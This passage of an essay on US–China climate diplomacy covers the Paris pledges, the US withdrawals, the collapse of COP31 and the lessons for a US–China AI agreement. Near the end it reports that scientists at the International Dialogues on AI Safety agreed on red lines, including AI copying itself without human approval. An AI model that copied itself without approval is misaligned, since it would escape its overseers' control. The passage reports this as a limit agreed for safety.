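The target for non-fossil energy is simpler to judge. Official Chinese figures put the share at about 11% in 2014 and 19.8% in 2024. It had been growing by almost a percentage point a year, so it very likely passed 20% in 2025. China had already raised its 2030 goal to around 25% in 2020. In September 2025 it promised to cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. This was its first pledge to reduce them, though smaller than many had expected, according to Reuters' *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*.

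### How much the pledges changed

The American negotiators had relied on the Clean Power Plan to show that they were serious. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before it took effect, and the first Trump administration repealed it. Power companies still reached its main goal in 2019 instead of 2030, cutting their emissions by 32% from the 2005 level. They did so mainly because gas, and later wind and solar, had become cheaper than coal. Coal-fired generation has fallen by 64% since 2007. Some companies may have closed old plants sooner because they expected stricter rules, but most of the decline would probably have happened without the announcement.

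American policy can still make a large difference to emissions. The change in Rhodium's forecast suggests that the recent repeals will make emissions cuts by 2035 between 12 and 21 percentage points smaller. But Congress greatly expanded those tax credits in 2022, eight years after the announcement, for reasons that included jobs and competition with China.

China's pledge is harder to separate from its other plans. A peak in 2024 is earlier than almost all the think-tank estimates behind the 2030 date. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain much of the difference, and China's government supported both industries because it wanted exports and less dependence on imported oil. A long slump in construction also reduced demand for cement and steel. In 2025 China's emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.1%, and total emissions fell only because cement production did.

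The pledge could have mattered more inside the Chinese government than outside it, because a public promise by Xi would have made the targets harder for officials to drop. But nobody knows how many tonnes of emissions this prevented. China kept pursuing its targets, and set stronger ones, after the United States left, which is the clearest evidence that it was acting for its own reasons.

### Two withdrawals and a suspension

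Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, less than nine months after Obama had joined it. Under Article 28, a country can give notice only after three years of membership and must then wait another year. The withdrawal therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

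While the delay kept the United States in the Paris Agreement, Trump's officials began repealing climate rules in 2017 and paid none of the $2 billion that the country still owed on its pledge to the Green Climate Fund.

Biden sent John Kerry back to the talks as climate envoy, and China brought Xie out of semi-retirement to meet him. They met more than fifty times between early 2021 and November 2023, according to the Taipei Times. In the last days of COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, they promised to work together, which gave the negotiators momentum and some of the wording of the final text.

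When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended the formal climate talks, along with several military and law-enforcement dialogues, although the two governments had no new dispute about climate. Kerry and Xie continued to talk privately, and Xie told reporters at that November's climate conference that they had been friends for 25 years. Biden and Xi agreed the same month to resume formal contacts, and a year later the envoys finished the Sunnylands Statement.

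Trump's government gave notice on 27 January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement again, and the withdrawal took effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025). The process was much faster this time because the three-year condition no longer applied.

He then went further than in his first term and, on 7 January 2026, ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the UNFCCC (WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026)). The country leaves the UNFCCC on 27 February 2027, according to a second notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). As of December 2026, the United States no longer belongs to the Paris Agreement but is still legally a member of the UNFCCC.

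In November 2026, twelve years after the climate announcement, the leaders of the United States and China met again in China around the time of an APEC summit. They and Vladimir Putin promised to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.

### The Paris Agreement without the United States

No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*.

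Argentina was the country most likely to follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement. President Javier Milei is an ally of Trump, has dismissed the human causes of climate change, and called his delegation home from the 2024 conference after a few days. Yet Argentina sent negotiators to the 2026 conference and submitted a new target shortly before it began. Avramow (2026) reported in *Falta de ambición* that the target arrived two years late and allowed higher emissions than before. Argentina stayed in the agreement but used the freedom it gives countries to choose weak targets.

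Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline to submit their 2035 emissions targets. In December 2024, Biden's government had announced a target of cutting US emissions to 61–66% below the 2005 level, but Trump returned to office a month later and abandoned it.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were 10% higher in 2025 than in 2015, according to CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025). The Global Carbon Project expects them to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because of the war. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Even so, the UN estimated in October 2026 that the world was heading for 2.6°C of warming this century (Perfil's *La ONU alertó que el mundo se encamina a un calentamiento* (2026)).

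The yearly conferences have become less productive too. The United States sent no delegation to COP30 in Brazil in 2025, according to Scientific American. COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text in the final hours. The text contained no clear references to cutting fossil fuel use or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out, while many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weaknesses.

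Governments adopted decisions on finance, adaptation and support for workers in fossil fuel industries. They could not agree on guidance for future national targets, so the issue returns to the agenda at the next session. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries supported a goal of getting 35% of the energy that consumers use from electricity by 2035.

Nuttall (2026), in *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks*, lists the US absence as one of the difficulties. An active American delegation might have helped broker a compromise, as it had in Paris, but the EU and the oil producers had disagreed just as sharply about fossil fuels at COP28, which Kerry and Xie both attended. China's foreign ministry said it was disappointed with the result but that there was no reason to lose faith in the multilateral process.

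The Paris Agreement has outlived the US–China understanding that helped produce it, at least as an institution. Its members still meet, report and submit targets, but they have had much more trouble strengthening those targets, which was the purpose of the five-year cycle. *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* (Hobson, Jessop and colleagues, 2026) describes exhausted negotiators questioning the future of the whole process.

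### Easy to make and easy to leave

Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, and a successor could withdraw by letter, also without the Senate. But Obama had little chance of making a more durable commitment, since the United States would otherwise probably not have joined.

Even Senate approval might not have protected the agreement. The Senate had consented to the UNFCCC in 1992, and Trump still gave notice of withdrawal on his own authority. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, calls this unlawful. The US Constitution sets out how the country enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Jimmy Carter had needed the Senate's consent to end a defence treaty with Taiwan.

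Senate approval may still make a president more reluctant to leave. The United States stayed in the UNFCCC for more than three decades, including Trump's first term, but has left the Paris Agreement twice. However, two agreements are limited evidence, and the UNFCCC also required less of the United States.

Returning has become harder. Just Security explains that a country must belong to the convention before it can belong to the Paris Agreement, and that rejoining both is simple under international law. But American lawyers disagree about whether a new president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote or would need another one. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States will have been outside the convention for almost two years by the next inauguration, in January 2029.

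Laws passed by Congress have not been permanent either. A new majority cut the clean-energy tax credits of 2022 only three years later. The equipment companies had already built was harder to undo, and American solar generation grew by 34% in 2025.

### A lapse in an AI agreement

A lapse in climate policy does damage slowly, because warming depends on the carbon dioxide that builds up over decades. A country can also partly make up for a lapse by cutting emissions faster later. The American shortfall in 2025 was roughly half a billion tonnes, or what the world emits in four or five days. The shortfall also did little harm to China's position, because Chinese companies went on selling solar panels and electric cars.

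In AI, the country that kept its promise could be worse off than if it had never made one. Suppose the United States and China agreed to delay training models above a certain level. If a new American president openly cancelled the agreement, China could resume training the same day, but it would do so at a disadvantage because the United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

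A hidden or gradual breach would be worse. After 2017 the United States remained in the Paris Agreement for more than three years while making little effort to meet its target. If China is eight months behind in AI, as McGuire estimates, eight months of cheating could double the gap if the United States did it, or close the gap if China did. The side that had kept to the agreement might not be able to catch up, especially if AI was by then speeding up AI research. A notice period like the one in Article 28 would help only if inspections continued until the period ended.

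Even a promise that does not slow either country down could lapse at a bad moment. If a government stopped testing new models for four months and a company published the weights of a dangerous model during that time, the government could not recall the model by resuming the tests.

Each side therefore has to judge how long the other's promise will last. In the earlier assurance game example, a country needed to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. American climate policy has reversed at each of the last three changes of president. A Chinese official who expected the same in AI would struggle to be that confident in any American promise that had to survive an election. An American official could have the same doubt about a Chinese promise that had to survive a crisis over Taiwan.

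### Whether modest promises last longer

Supporters of a US–China understanding can reply that it should contain only promises each government would want to keep anyway, along with regular contact between officials. Their best example is the deal on refrigerants called HFCs, which began with Obama and Xi in 2013. It won support from both American parties because American manufacturers had developed substitutes for HFCs and expected to profit from selling them. Trump signed a law to phase HFCs down in December 2020, as part of a large spending bill. The Senate approved the Kigali amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, a month after China suspended the climate talks.

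China's climate targets also support the argument, since they suited its industrial plans and China did not abandon them when the United States twice withdrew from the Paris Agreement. The American target failed because it required faster change than the government could secure at home.

But a promise that suits a government's existing plans will often last because it changes so little. The HFC deal is encouraging partly because it changed more, turning separate national interests into a worldwide timetable. Promises to test whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons could do the same. A promise to stop racing probably could not, because governments would be more tempted to break it as the technology became more valuable.

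Working channels have a worse record. Beijing cut off the climate talks over Taiwan even though the talks served its interests. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears the same could happen with an AI hotline. Official AI talks also lapsed for two years after the 2024 Geneva meeting, during which the American president changed.

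The contacts that survived, like Kerry's with Xie, were mostly personal or unofficial. Stern told NewsChina that he had met Xie more than a hundred times. He also said he expected climate cooperation under Trump to continue between cities, states and private experts, "but not the same as before".

In China Focus, Yaqi Li shows that researchers have kept up similar contacts on AI. Scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing session in March 2024, they agreed on five things AI should not do, including copying itself without human approval. Li says these contacts have lasted partly because they need no diplomatic agreement. They also have little effect on policy. For instance, there is no procedure for passing the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary of AI terms to the American agency that writes technical standards.

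An incident channel between the two governments would need both the authority of an official line and the resilience of these private contacts. Having technical staff on each side exchange routine warnings every week could improve its chances, because they would already know one another when a serious warning came. Either government could still order its staff to stop answering, as China ordered its climate officials to do in 2022.
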